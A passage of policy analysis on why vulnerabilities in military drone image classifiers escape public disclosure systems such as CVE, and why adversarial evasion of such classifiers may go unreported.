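These studies are about AI systems in general, but some of their reasoning also applies to a classifier that picks out vehicles in military drone images. The clearest obstacle is that outsiders have no access. An independent researcher cannot buy the system, query it or compare two versions, and the armed forces have good reason to keep both the model and its errors secret.

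The CVE rules would exclude many military classifiers even if someone found a flaw in them, because CVE Numbering Authorities should not assign identifiers to products that were never publicly available. The exclusion makes sense for a list that helps the public manage its own products. It also means the absence of CVE records for military classifiers is no evidence that they resist evasion.

Unclear ownership may be less of a problem for military models, since a military buyer can require its supplier to take responsibility and report failures privately. Military models, like civilian ones, have no reliable fix. The buyer can learn from research papers that a type of classifier is vulnerable, but not how often its own classifier fails with its particular cameras, training data and operating conditions.

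The consequences of an error also depend on where the system is used. Bieringer and colleagues compare a vision system that confuses red and green in a self-driving car with one that makes the same mistake at a supermarket checkout, where it might only mix up two kinds of apple. A test on a civilian product could likewise reveal an error that matters little there but would be serious in a system that helps select targets.

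Public records cover some of the software inside a military system. If a drone's classifier runs on PyTorch, its supplier can look up PyTorch's CVE records and install the fixes. But if a pattern painted on a truck makes the classifier report a civilian car, the only people who know may be those who tested for it or the enemy who painted it.
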